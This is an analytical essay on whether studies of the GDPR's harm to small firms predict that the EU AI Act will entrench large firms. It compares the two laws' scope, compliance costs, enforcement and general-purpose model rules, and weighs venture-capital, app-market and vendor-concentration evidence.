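# Does evidence on the GDPR tell us what the EU AI Act will do?

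## The two laws and the inference in dispute

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, enforceable since May 2018. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages that run to August 2028. Many economists have found that the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones. Critics of the AI Act use those findings to predict entrenchment, a lasting gain for large established firms over small or new ones.

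The inference has three steps:

1. The GDPR favoured large firms.
2. The AI Act resembles the GDPR.
3. So the AI Act will favour large firms.

The premise to test is the second, that the two laws are alike. It matters whether they are alike in who has to comply, what compliance requires, and how much of the compliance cost is fixed, meaning that it stays the same whatever the firm's sales. It matters less that both laws come from the same legislature, reach firms outside Europe and carry fines that scale with worldwide revenue, because a law could have all those features and still leave small firms no worse off relative to large ones. Those who reject the inference say that the AI Act is a different kind of law, closer to product safety rules.

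### How the GDPR works

The GDPR applies to organisations that handle personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person, such as a payroll or a customer list. It has no size threshold and is not limited to particular sectors, so nearly every organisation in the EU has duties under it. Foreign organisations also have duties if they sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour there.

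Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and the regulation offers six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation on the organisation
- the protection of someone's life
- a task in the public interest
- the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests outweigh them

Consent gets most of the public attention because of cookie banners, but much ordinary business relies on the other five legal bases. A shop that posts a parcel, for example, can use the customer's address without asking for consent because it needs the address to fulfil the contract.

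Under the GDPR, individuals can demand a copy of their data, have it corrected and in many cases deleted, and object to some uses of it. They also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Organisations have to keep the data secure, record what they do with it, sign contracts with suppliers that handle it, and write an impact assessment before any use likely to carry a high risk.

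National data-protection authorities enforce the rules. They can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. They act almost entirely after the fact. With rare exceptions, a firm can start using data in a new way without first showing anyone its paperwork.

### How the AI Act works

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on what an AI system is for. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and the description below follows the amended text.

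The strictest rules are outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. The Omnibus added the newest ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways under Article 6 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked. The first, based on product safety, covers AI that is a safety component of a product under existing EU safety law, or is itself such a product, where that law requires a third-party assessment. Software in a surgical robot is an example. Features that only improve performance are not covered. Skadden's *AI Act Update*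 (2026), a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, gives the example of a program that decides the order in which a lift stops at different floors. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope and into its own sectoral law.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A provider (the firm that puts the system on the market) can argue that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. A provider whose system profiles people cannot make this argument.

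The provider of a high-risk system must:

- run a risk-management process over the system's whole life, with testing against metrics it fixed in advance
- check its training and test data for relevance, gaps and bias
- write technical documentation and instructions for use
- build in automatic logs, and the means for a person to override or stop the system
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
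- maintain a quality-management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reports and staff responsibilities

The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment before the first sale and affix the CE mark, which also appears on toys and toasters. The GDPR has no general counterpart to this assessment. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, outside assessors are currently relevant only for biometric systems within Annex III. AI in regulated products follows the procedure set by the product's own safety law.

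Harmonised standards should make this easier, since a firm that follows one can presume it complies with the matching requirement, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had by then published a single standard, on quality management. Until the rest arrive, each provider has to work out largely for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate", which is probably easier for a firm with its own compliance department.

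The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep the logs for at least six months. Employers must tell their workers about a high-risk system before using it on them. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that use the system for credit scoring, must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. They can reuse parts of the impact assessment they wrote for the GDPR.

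Transparency duties apply below the high-risk category. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, generators of synthetic images or text must mark their output, and deployers must label deepfakes. The Act adds almost nothing for other systems, which make up most of AI. All providers and deployers must, however, take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff, though the Omnibus softened this duty so that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

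Small firms can meet some of the high-risk duties in simpler ways. They can fill in a simplified documentation form, which outside assessors must accept, and can simplify how they meet parts of the quality-management requirement. The European Union extended the simplified form to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 staff. The substance of the duties stays the same, because the relief must not lower the level of protection.

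### General-purpose models

Large language models are hard to classify by purpose because one model can serve thousands of purposes. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that don't depend on what the model is used for. Under Article 53, providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

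Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU market. Providers must evaluate these models, including through deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a provider above it can contest the classification.

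Reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million in chip rental. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the total takes about seven million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A ten-person software firm is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, but a well-funded start-up could.

Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. A provider that signs up must allocate four separate responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and back them with staff, money and computing power. This structure suits a company that is large or expects to become large.

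Relief in this tier depends more on whether the model is open than on the provider's size. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. A small provider of a closed model gets no exemption, though a recital calls for simpler ways to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for small firms. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55.

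### The timetable

The Omnibus's most important effect was to change when duties begin. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the text on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun. According to the recitals, late standards and late national authorities led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

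| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties (models already on the market have until August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement of the GPAI duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for intimate images and child abuse material; marking duties for older content generators |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
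| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties are the part of the Act that most resembles a compliance burden on ordinary software firms. They do not yet bind anyone, so every claim about their effect on competition is a forecast.

One transitional rule could help entrench existing firms. A high-risk system on the market before its start date stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. Under the recitals to the Omnibus, selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. (Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.) A vendor already selling hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same product, while a newcomer in January 2028 must comply from the first sale. This favours early firms over late ones, but not necessarily large firms over small ones.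 The advantage may also matter less than it seems where products change often.

### Two firms under both laws

A web shop might use advertising trackers, which record what visitors look at so that ad companies can target them. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires the visitor's consent before the shop places a tracker. The GDPR sets the standard for that consent, which the visitor must give freely, for a specific purpose and by a clear action, and must be able to withdraw as easily. The shop also needs a privacy notice, agreements with the ad companies and a way to answer requests for access or deletion. It handles the rest of its customer data on other legal bases, such as the sales contract for deliveries and tax law for invoices.

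Under the AI Act the same shop has almost nothing to do. Any use of AI by the ad company to pick which shoes to show is not a listed use. If the shop adds a customer-service chatbot, the chatbot's provider must make it identify itself as a machine. Job advertisements are an exception. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the employment entry in Annex III covers AI that places targeted job advertisements, so from December 2027 the shop could become the deployer of a high-risk system if it used such AI to advertise a warehouse job.

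A ten-person firm that sells employers software for ranking job applicants falls under the GDPR because CVs are personal data, although many of the duties fall on the employer. The employer is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data, so it needs a legal basis and must inform the applicants. The software firm is usually a "processor" that acts on the employer's instructions, and must have a contract, keep records and secure the data. If it reuses the CVs to train its own model, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. The right against fully automated decisions may also apply to the firm's rankings. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A ranking that recruiters seldom overrule looks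 similar to such a score.

From December 2027 the firm will also be the provider of a high-risk system, with little room to argue otherwise. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 name tools that "score, rank or shortlist candidates", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Skadden adds that a human recruiter's final say does not change the classification. The exemption for minor tasks does not cover profiling, and ranking people by their suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling. The firm's ten people must therefore meet all the provider duties, though they can use the simplified form and do the conformity assessment themselves. Their customers take on the deployer's duties.

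The help that suppliers must give them depends on what they build with. If they license a language model as a component, the supplier must agree in writing to give them the information and technical access they need to comply. If they instead turn a finished general-purpose assistant into a ranking tool, they become the provider of that tool. In that case, as Osborne Clarke shows, Article 25 doesn't require the assistant's maker to give them documentation if the maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

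The maximum fines also differ more than the headline percentages do. If the firm has annual revenue of €1 million, the most it could be fined for breaching its high-risk duties under the AI Act is €30,000, because the Act limits fines for small firms to the lower of €15 million and 3% of revenue. The Omnibus extended this cap to small mid-caps. The GDPR applies the higher of its two figures to firms of every size, so its maximum for the same ten-person firm is €20 million, although authorities have to keep fines proportionate, which rules out anything close to that.

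## The case that the GDPR findings carry over

Critics of the AI Act worry about companies like a ten-person maker of hiring software. They argue that a small firm needs much the same paperwork as a large one to sell the same product, so compliance takes a larger share of the small firm's sales. They treat the GDPR as evidence of what the effects will be.

### Who makes the argument

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) makes this case in comments to the European Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws. It calls the GDPR evidence "a cautionary precedent", citing a fall in venture deals and greater concentration among website vendors. It expects similar effects as further laws accumulate, because each adds fixed costs that large firms absorb more easily than a two-person startup, which "cannot maintain a compliance department".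 ICLE calls this a "compliance paradox", in which rules meant to constrain large platforms end up shielding them from challengers.

This claim is mainly about the accumulation of laws. ICLE lists the AI Act with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Data Act, and gives the example of a health-technology start-up that may fall under six laws at once. It doesn't estimate the effect of the AI Act alone, and it acknowledges that the Act contains fairly extensive provisions to support smaller firms.

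Sánchez de la Cruz (2025) makes the argument more directly in *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, published by EPICENTER, a network of twelve pro-market think tanks. He writes that the GDPR pattern "may recur" under the AI Act, and points to the duties on high-risk systems, such as bias testing and conformity assessment, and to the more than 30 national agencies that will enforce them. But his account of the Act is out of date. In July 2025 he described the rules on general-purpose models as proposed amendments, though the Act containing them had been in force for eleven months.

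Others find the same pattern in the GDPR but draw narrower conclusions from it. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, says that the GDPR imposes high fixed costs and gives larger firms a comparative advantage. It criticizes the AI Act on different grounds, arguing that the Act demands accuracy that competition would probably deliver anyway. *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (Martens, 2025), also from Bruegel, says that the GDPR helped to concentrate user data in big technology firms. Martens compares the AI Act to the GDPR in terms of legal uncertainty, not concentration.

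*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), finds that the GDPR's largely fixed costs fall disproportionately on smaller firms and independent AI developers. CERRE applies this finding to the GDPR and to the Commission's recent proposals for simplifying EU digital rules, some of which it thinks could strengthen incumbents further. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.

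In *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (2024), the law professor John Yun reviews 31 empirical studies of the GDPR and calls the experience a cautionary tale for other privacy laws. He raises similar questions about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, but concedes that their effects "may be quite different". He doesn't mention the AI Act there. In a separate chapter, *The Folly of AI Regulation* (2024), he argues for restraint in regulating AI, on the general ground that a rule can reduce a specific harm and still do net damage by slowing innovation.

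Of these authors, only ICLE and EPICENTER apply findings about the GDPR's effects on small firms to the AI Act, and neither works through what the Act would cost a particular firm.

### Fixed costs under the GDPR

The GDPR's compliance costs rise with a firm's size, but they can still take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. Bruegel cites an estimate from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness that these costs are up to €500,000 a year for small and medium-sized firms and up to €10 million for large organisations. The upper limit for large organisations is twenty times higher, but their sales may be thousands of times higher. A firm with €5 million in revenue that paid €500,000 would lose 10% of it, while a firm with €10 billion in revenue that paid €10 million would lose 0.1%.

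The best-known study of the consequences concerns venture capital. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, circulated a first version six months after the GDPR became enforceable. For the version published in 2021 they took deals from two investment databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, and compared EU ventures with ventures in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after May 2018. If the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the gap that opened after that date measures the law's effect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, the publisher's announcement, places the drop within one year of enforcement. Relative to the United States, EU ventures had 26.1% fewer deals a month. (Sánchez de la Cruz presents this as a decline from 2016 to 2021, which misdescribes a before-and-after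 comparison around May 2018.)

The fall was steepest for ventures no more than three years old, for data-driven firms and for firms selling to consumers. The result for young firms fits the fixed-cost account, since they have the least revenue to spread a cost over. The result for data-driven firms fits less well, because it suggests that limits on using data mattered as well as paperwork. The study compares European start-ups with American ones, not small firms with large ones. It therefore supports entrenchment only indirectly, because fewer funded start-ups should mean fewer challengers later.

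A drop in US investment seems to explain part of the shortfall in EU venture funding. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that US investors became less active in the EU after May 2018, especially in newer and data-related ventures. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) add that established US investors became less likely to lead a group of investors or fund a venture alone. CERRE cautions against blaming the GDPR for the whole shortfall, since investors also cite Europe's fragmented capital markets and the difficulty of scaling up there.

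Rebecca Janßen and three co-authors studied apps on Google's Play Store, many of them from very small developers, from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to exit and halved the entry of new ones. In their model of the long run, consumer surplus (what apps are worth to users beyond what they pay) is 32% lower. According to Yun, the co-authors considered whether the law had merely cleared out bad apps and concluded that it had probably also kept some apps that would have succeeded from launching. That is plausible, because developers rarely know in advance which apps will succeed, so a higher cost of launching deters good apps as well as bad ones.

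Mert Demirer and co-authors measured the GDPR's effect by firm size. They used confidential records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021 and compared EU firms with similar US firms. After the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing than the comparison implied they otherwise would have. They then calculated the tax on data storage that would have produced the same cutback. It was 25% for the smallest firms and fell steadily as firms got larger.

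This is good evidence that the GDPR burdened small firms more than large ones. But Demirer and co-authors estimated a burden that raises the price of storing each additional gigabyte, not a fixed cost such as a lawyer's fee for a privacy policy. The finding therefore carries over to the AI Act only to the extent that the Act also makes data more expensive to use. The duty to check training data for gaps and bias might do that for high-risk systems.

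Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente come closer to ICLE's argument. Using data on firms in 61 countries and 34 industries, they estimated that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by 8% and sales by 2%. Because profits fell much more than sales, they concluded that the law had hurt firms mainly by raising their costs. Small technology companies lost almost twice the average percentage of their profits, while large ones avoided the decline. In a study of the law's first year, Heli Koski and Nelli Valmari likewise found that, among data-intensive companies, small and medium-sized European firms did worst.

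### What one high-risk system would cost

The Commission estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act in its 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal. For an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or €9,000 to €14,500 in total.

These figures leave out the cost of building a quality-management system from scratch. A supporting study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, put that at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The table shows each cost as a share of one year's sales.

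| Cost | Firm with €500,000 in sales | Firm with €500 million in sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements and verification, one system (€9,000–14,500) | 1.8–2.9% | 0.0018–0.0029% |
| New quality-management system (€193,000–330,000) | 39–66% | 0.039–0.066% |
| Yearly upkeep of that system (€71,400) | 14% | 0.014% |

The small firm's share is a thousand times the large firm's in every row because the same cost is divided by very different sales, so the ratio doesn't show whether the small firm could bear the cost. A one-off cost of 2% or 3% of sales would hurt but probably wouldn't keep many firms out of the market, while a cost of 39% to 66% could. The fixed-cost argument therefore depends heavily on how many small providers would have to build a quality-management system from scratch, and how elaborate it would have to be.

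The sum assumes that both firms sell a single high-risk system, pay the same for it, charge the whole cost to one year, and would have done none of the work without the law. Each assumption is open to doubt:

- A large firm may sell many high-risk systems. With twenty, its share in the first row rises to between 0.036% and 0.058%, still far below the small firm's.
- Some small firms already have a quality-management system because their customers demand one, and would only need to adapt it.
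- A product that sells for five years can spread its initial cost over five years of revenue.
- A careful developer would test its software and write instructions anyway, so only part of the work is an added cost.

The estimates could also be too low. ICLE points to the Digital Markets Act, for which the Commission projected compliance costs of about €21–28 million across all the large platforms covered. Amazon later said its own costs were "multiple orders of magnitude" higher. Amazon has an interest in a high figure, and the Digital Markets Act requires platforms to redesign their services, so the AI Act estimates need not contain the same error. Still, if the Commission's per-system estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the cost would be 18–29% of the small firm's sales and at most 0.03% of the large firm's.

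The Act's relief for small firms only partly reduces their compliance costs. Besides the simplified documentation form, the Act requires fees for conformity assessment to reflect the provider's size and gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under an authority's supervision. Lower fees do little for the hiring-software firm because it carries out its own assessment. The simplified approach to quality management matters more because quality management is the largest cost in the table. If, for illustration, this approach cut the set-up cost by three-quarters, the small firm would still spend 10–17% of a year's sales.

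The relief does not reduce the engineering work. A small firm may have less to do if its product is simpler, but having only ten employees does not lower the Act's engineering requirements.

### Legal uncertainty

A vague law adds to the fixed cost, because each firm has to pay someone to work out what the law requires. Uncertainty can also favour large firms because a company with ample cash can survive a wrong guess or a long court case.

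The GDPR has produced many such cases. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a student paper from Stanford Law School, describes a dispute over Meta's advertising. Shortly before the GDPR became enforceable, Meta's Irish subsidiary changed its terms of service so that it could treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users and avoid asking for consent. The Irish authority initially accepted this, but other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, overruled it. The Irish authority announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, more than four years after the change.

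Meta could afford a long dispute. In Ireland an appeal delays payment of a fine, and Zhou reports that companies had paid only about 0.6% of the nearly €3 billion in GDPR fines that the Irish authority issued between 2020 and October 2024. A ten-person firm would struggle to finance such a long dispute, although it is also much less likely to be targeted.

AI has made the GDPR's open terms harder to apply. *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) argues that the rules on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure fit generative AI so badly that they create legal uncertainty. According to Martens, disagreement among national authorities over training data delayed several advanced AI models in the EU by nearly a year. Such uncertainty slows products down, but it can hold back the largest firms too, and ICLE's examples of late arrivals include Google's Gemini and AI Overviews.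 It is therefore weaker evidence for entrenchment than the fixed-cost studies.

Under the AI Act, the uncertainty is mainly about the harmonised standards, most of which were still unfinished in October 2026. Martens argues that the Commission could prolong the problem by responding with more guidance. The original Act had already led to about two dozen implementing acts and guidelines, and he expects new guidance to take years. He adds that the industry groups that develop the guidance are not always representative, a concern for small firms that cannot spare staff for committee work.

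The postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 weakens this argument, because it gives the standards bodies another year to finish before anyone has to comply. The one standard published so far also covers quality management, the most expensive item in the table above. If the rest are published in time, a small provider could follow them and have much less to interpret. Otherwise, providers will face open-ended duties, much as firms did under the GDPR in 2018.

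Zhou sees the closest resemblance between the two laws in their enforcement, since both rely mainly on national authorities. Under the GDPR, Germany, Spain and Italy imposed just over half of the 2,208 fines issued between May 2018 and May 2021. Seven authorities, including Ireland's and Luxembourg's, imposed fewer than ten each. German authorities employed close to 1,200 people, while those of Belgium, Croatia and Romania averaged 50. Zhou expects similar unevenness under the AI Act because countries are already setting up enforcement differently. Spain chose a single authority, while Finland proposed to divide the work among ten existing ones.

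The AI Act also lacks the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads in cross-border cases. Zhou thinks its absence could add to the administrative burden of dealing with several authorities, which would presumably weigh most on small exporters. But leaving it out also removes an advantage for large firms. Under the GDPR, multinationals could choose their lead authority by choosing where to base themselves, while a start-up with one office had no such choice.

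Zhou expects enforcement to improve in some respects, because the risk tiers should let authorities concentrate on dangerous systems. GDPR authorities have had to deal with matters as small as a bank's failure to erase a wrong phone number. The tiers are part of a structure that Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace to European product-safety law. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, were less hopeful about the draft Act. They expected enforcement to be hard because the draft relied on firms to assess their own risks, and those assessments would be technically difficult to check.

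The comparison with GDPR enforcement largely fails for general-purpose models. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for these models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities cannot enforce those rules themselves or override the Office's decisions. Zhou concludes that this leaves no room for the inconsistency seen under the GDPR. A start-up that trains a large model will not face 27 interpretations of the same article, although it may still have to wait for the AI Office to settle on one.

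## The case that they do not carry over

The GDPR's measured effects should recur under the AI Act only if the AI Act can cause them in the same way. Both laws impose fixed compliance costs, which are one likely cause of those effects. But the GDPR also made many firms ask people for consent and made it riskier to share data with other companies, and the AI Act has no comparable rules. If those rules caused most of the harm to small firms, the GDPR findings are weak evidence about the AI Act.

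### Consent and data sharing

Consent can favour large firms because people give it firm by firm. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, modelled a user choosing between a general website, which covers all the user's interests fairly well, and a specialist site, which covers a few of them better. Consenting takes a fixed amount of effort per site, so the user agrees only if the site adds enough to justify that effort.

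Suppose the specialist covers a fifth of the user's interests at a quality of 1.5, and the general site covers everything at a quality of 1. To a user who already has the general site, the specialist adds 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.1. To a user who already has the specialist, the general site adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the bother of consenting is 0.2, the user consents only to the general site. The specialist can still show untargeted advertising but earns less per visit, and some specialists that would have entered the market stay out. Campbell and colleagues found the effect strongest for services with little price flexibility, such as free websites, which cannot make up for the bother by charging less.

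Almost nothing in the AI Act works this way. The Act does not require an employer to get an applicant's consent before ranking their CV with a high-risk system. As a small exception, Kaminski and Selbst mention that firms testing AI systems in real-world conditions need the test subjects' informed consent.

The GDPR can also favour large firms by discouraging data sharing. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), it makes it harder for third parties to use data but treats many uses by the company that controls the data as legitimate. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect what it needs directly, while a small advertising firm often depends on data from other companies' websites.

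Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, measured what happened to the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, audience measurement and video hosting. Throughout 2018, they visited more than 27,000 sites drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They appeared to the sites as a user in France and used software to record which vendors each site contacted. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of vendors' squared market shares, which runs from near 0 for many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

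| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor use, all types | −15% | About the earlier level |
| Vendor use, advertising | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | +0.6% |
| Concentration, advertising | +25% | +6% |

Three-quarters of the initial drop in vendor use came within two days of the enforcement deadline, so the GDPR is the obvious cause. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%. Both companies still lost customers (Google Analytics went from 78% of sites to 72%), but their competitors lost proportionally more.

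Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. Among the four largest categories of vendor, only advertising was still more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures because vendor use had been growing for years and might have risen further without the GDPR, and they had no clean control group to test this. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have decided it was safe to add vendors again. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of apps on the UK Google Play Store, likewise found little change in which tracking companies the apps used. Outside advertising, these studies provide only weak evidence of a lasting gain for large firms.

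The vendor study also suggests that consent had little to do with the rise in concentration it measured. Concentration rose by 25 index points both on sites that had a known consent tool and on sites that didn't. One reason may be that sites made consent easy. Johnson and colleagues cite an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular EU sites, which found that none listed its vendors on the first consent screen. The vendor study doesn't refute the model of Campbell and colleagues, which is about whether users accept a site, not how the site picks its suppliers.

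Websites' own choice of suppliers seems to have caused the shift towards large vendors under the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues suggest that business customers may favour large vendors because they expect a better product or better compliance, which limits the customer's own legal risk. An employer buying hiring software under the AI Act in 2028 might reason the same way. But websites used more than four advertising vendors on average and could reduce their exposure by dropping a few, while an employer probably needs only one ranking tool. A small provider's software will also carry the same CE mark as a large provider's, although a careful buyer will know that both providers assessed themselves.

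The use of personal data mattered more to the rise in concentration than consent did. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 6% among the rest. That gap is the study's best evidence that much of the effect came from rules specific to data. Those rules still bind AI firms that use personal data, but any harm from the rules is an effect of the GDPR, and the AI Act doesn't add to it.

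### How many firms the high-risk duties reach

The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation, including governments and non-profits (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*). The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a much smaller group. The Commission originally estimated that they would cover 5–15% of the EU's AI market (Siegmann and Anderljung 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*). Voss, a member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10% figure assumed in the Commission's impact assessment (Voss 2022, *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*). Voss thought the draft defined high-risk too broadly for that figure and asked for a substitute assessment.

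Studies of real systems found higher shares. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the German organisation appliedAI, classed 18% of 106 systems for use in companies as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% or so could not be clearly classified, which means the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures are based on drafts of the Act. The analysis also did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk, as appliedAI notes in its *Risk Classification Database*, so the share under the final text may be lower.

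*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German AI start-ups and dates from after the Act entered into force. Of the 559 the institute could classify, 25% were high-risk, 26% had only transparency duties and 48% were low-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23% if none of the other 69 were high-risk and 34% if all of them were. The institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, so these are shares of firms and can't be compared directly with the Commission's share of the market. The share of firms is more useful for a question about small firms.

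So roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of these start-ups would escape the high-risk duties, while very few could escape the GDPR. The average effect across all AI firms should therefore be smaller. But we can't infer from the number of firms affected how badly the law affects each of them. The ten-person maker of hiring software has the same paperwork whether high-risk systems are 5% of the market or 50%. A narrow law could even increase concentration in the markets it covers, because founders and investors can move to a market with fewer rules and leave the regulated one to established firms.

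Firms outside the high-risk tier also have to establish that they are outside it. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) say that classification is complex and requires legal, technical and domain-specific expertise. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) reports the same difficulty with the draft Act, as its computer scientists and legal scholars each recognised high-risk systems that the other group did not. A small firm may have to hire one or both kinds of expert. The Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for consultation until 23 July 2026, should make classification cheaper because they include practical examples.

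### Who pays for the general-purpose duties

The rules for general-purpose models seem to burden incumbents rather than protect them, since the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. Kaminski and Selbst cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which had studied more than 300 models by May 2025 and found about 20 above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The number has probably grown since. The Act's criteria for systemic risk also include a presumption based on reach, which applies once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users. A small developer below both thresholds usually has no duty to evaluate its model for systemic risk or report serious incidents, which gives it a cost advantage over the leaders.

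A start-up that trains a model above the threshold loses the advantage of lighter duties and must meet the full set with far less revenue than Google has. The tier therefore helps small developers that stay behind the frontier more than it helps those that try to challenge the leaders, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

Large developers will also try to pass their costs on to customers. Suppose a developer spends €20 million a year on these duties and sells €2 billion worth of access to its models. If it passed on the whole cost, customers who pay by usage would pay about 1% more whatever their size, although the largest might negotiate a discount. The developer's fixed cost would become a variable cost for its customers, and that favours the large ones much less than a fixed cost would.

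Firms that modify a model can also face fixed costs. If a company that makes hiring software fine-tunes a general-purpose system (trains it further on the company's own data) to rank applicants, the company has all the provider's duties, even though someone else built the model and understands it better.

Fine-tuning for ordinary uses is much less of a problem. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third would cost about $4.6 million in chip rental at $2 per chip-hour, far more than a small firm would normally spend on fine-tuning.

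Companies that make both the model and the product have a further, modest advantage. The AI Office can supervise a system if the same company provides both the system and its underlying model. An independent firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model generally answers to national authorities, which may interpret the Act differently.

### A law about data and a law about products

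Wolff and colleagues explain that the GDPR gives people rights over the data that goes into a process, while the draft AI Act set duties according to the risk in how people use the output. This fits the argument about data sharing, because Demirer and co-authors measured a burden on an input when they found that the GDPR acted like a tax on cloud storage.

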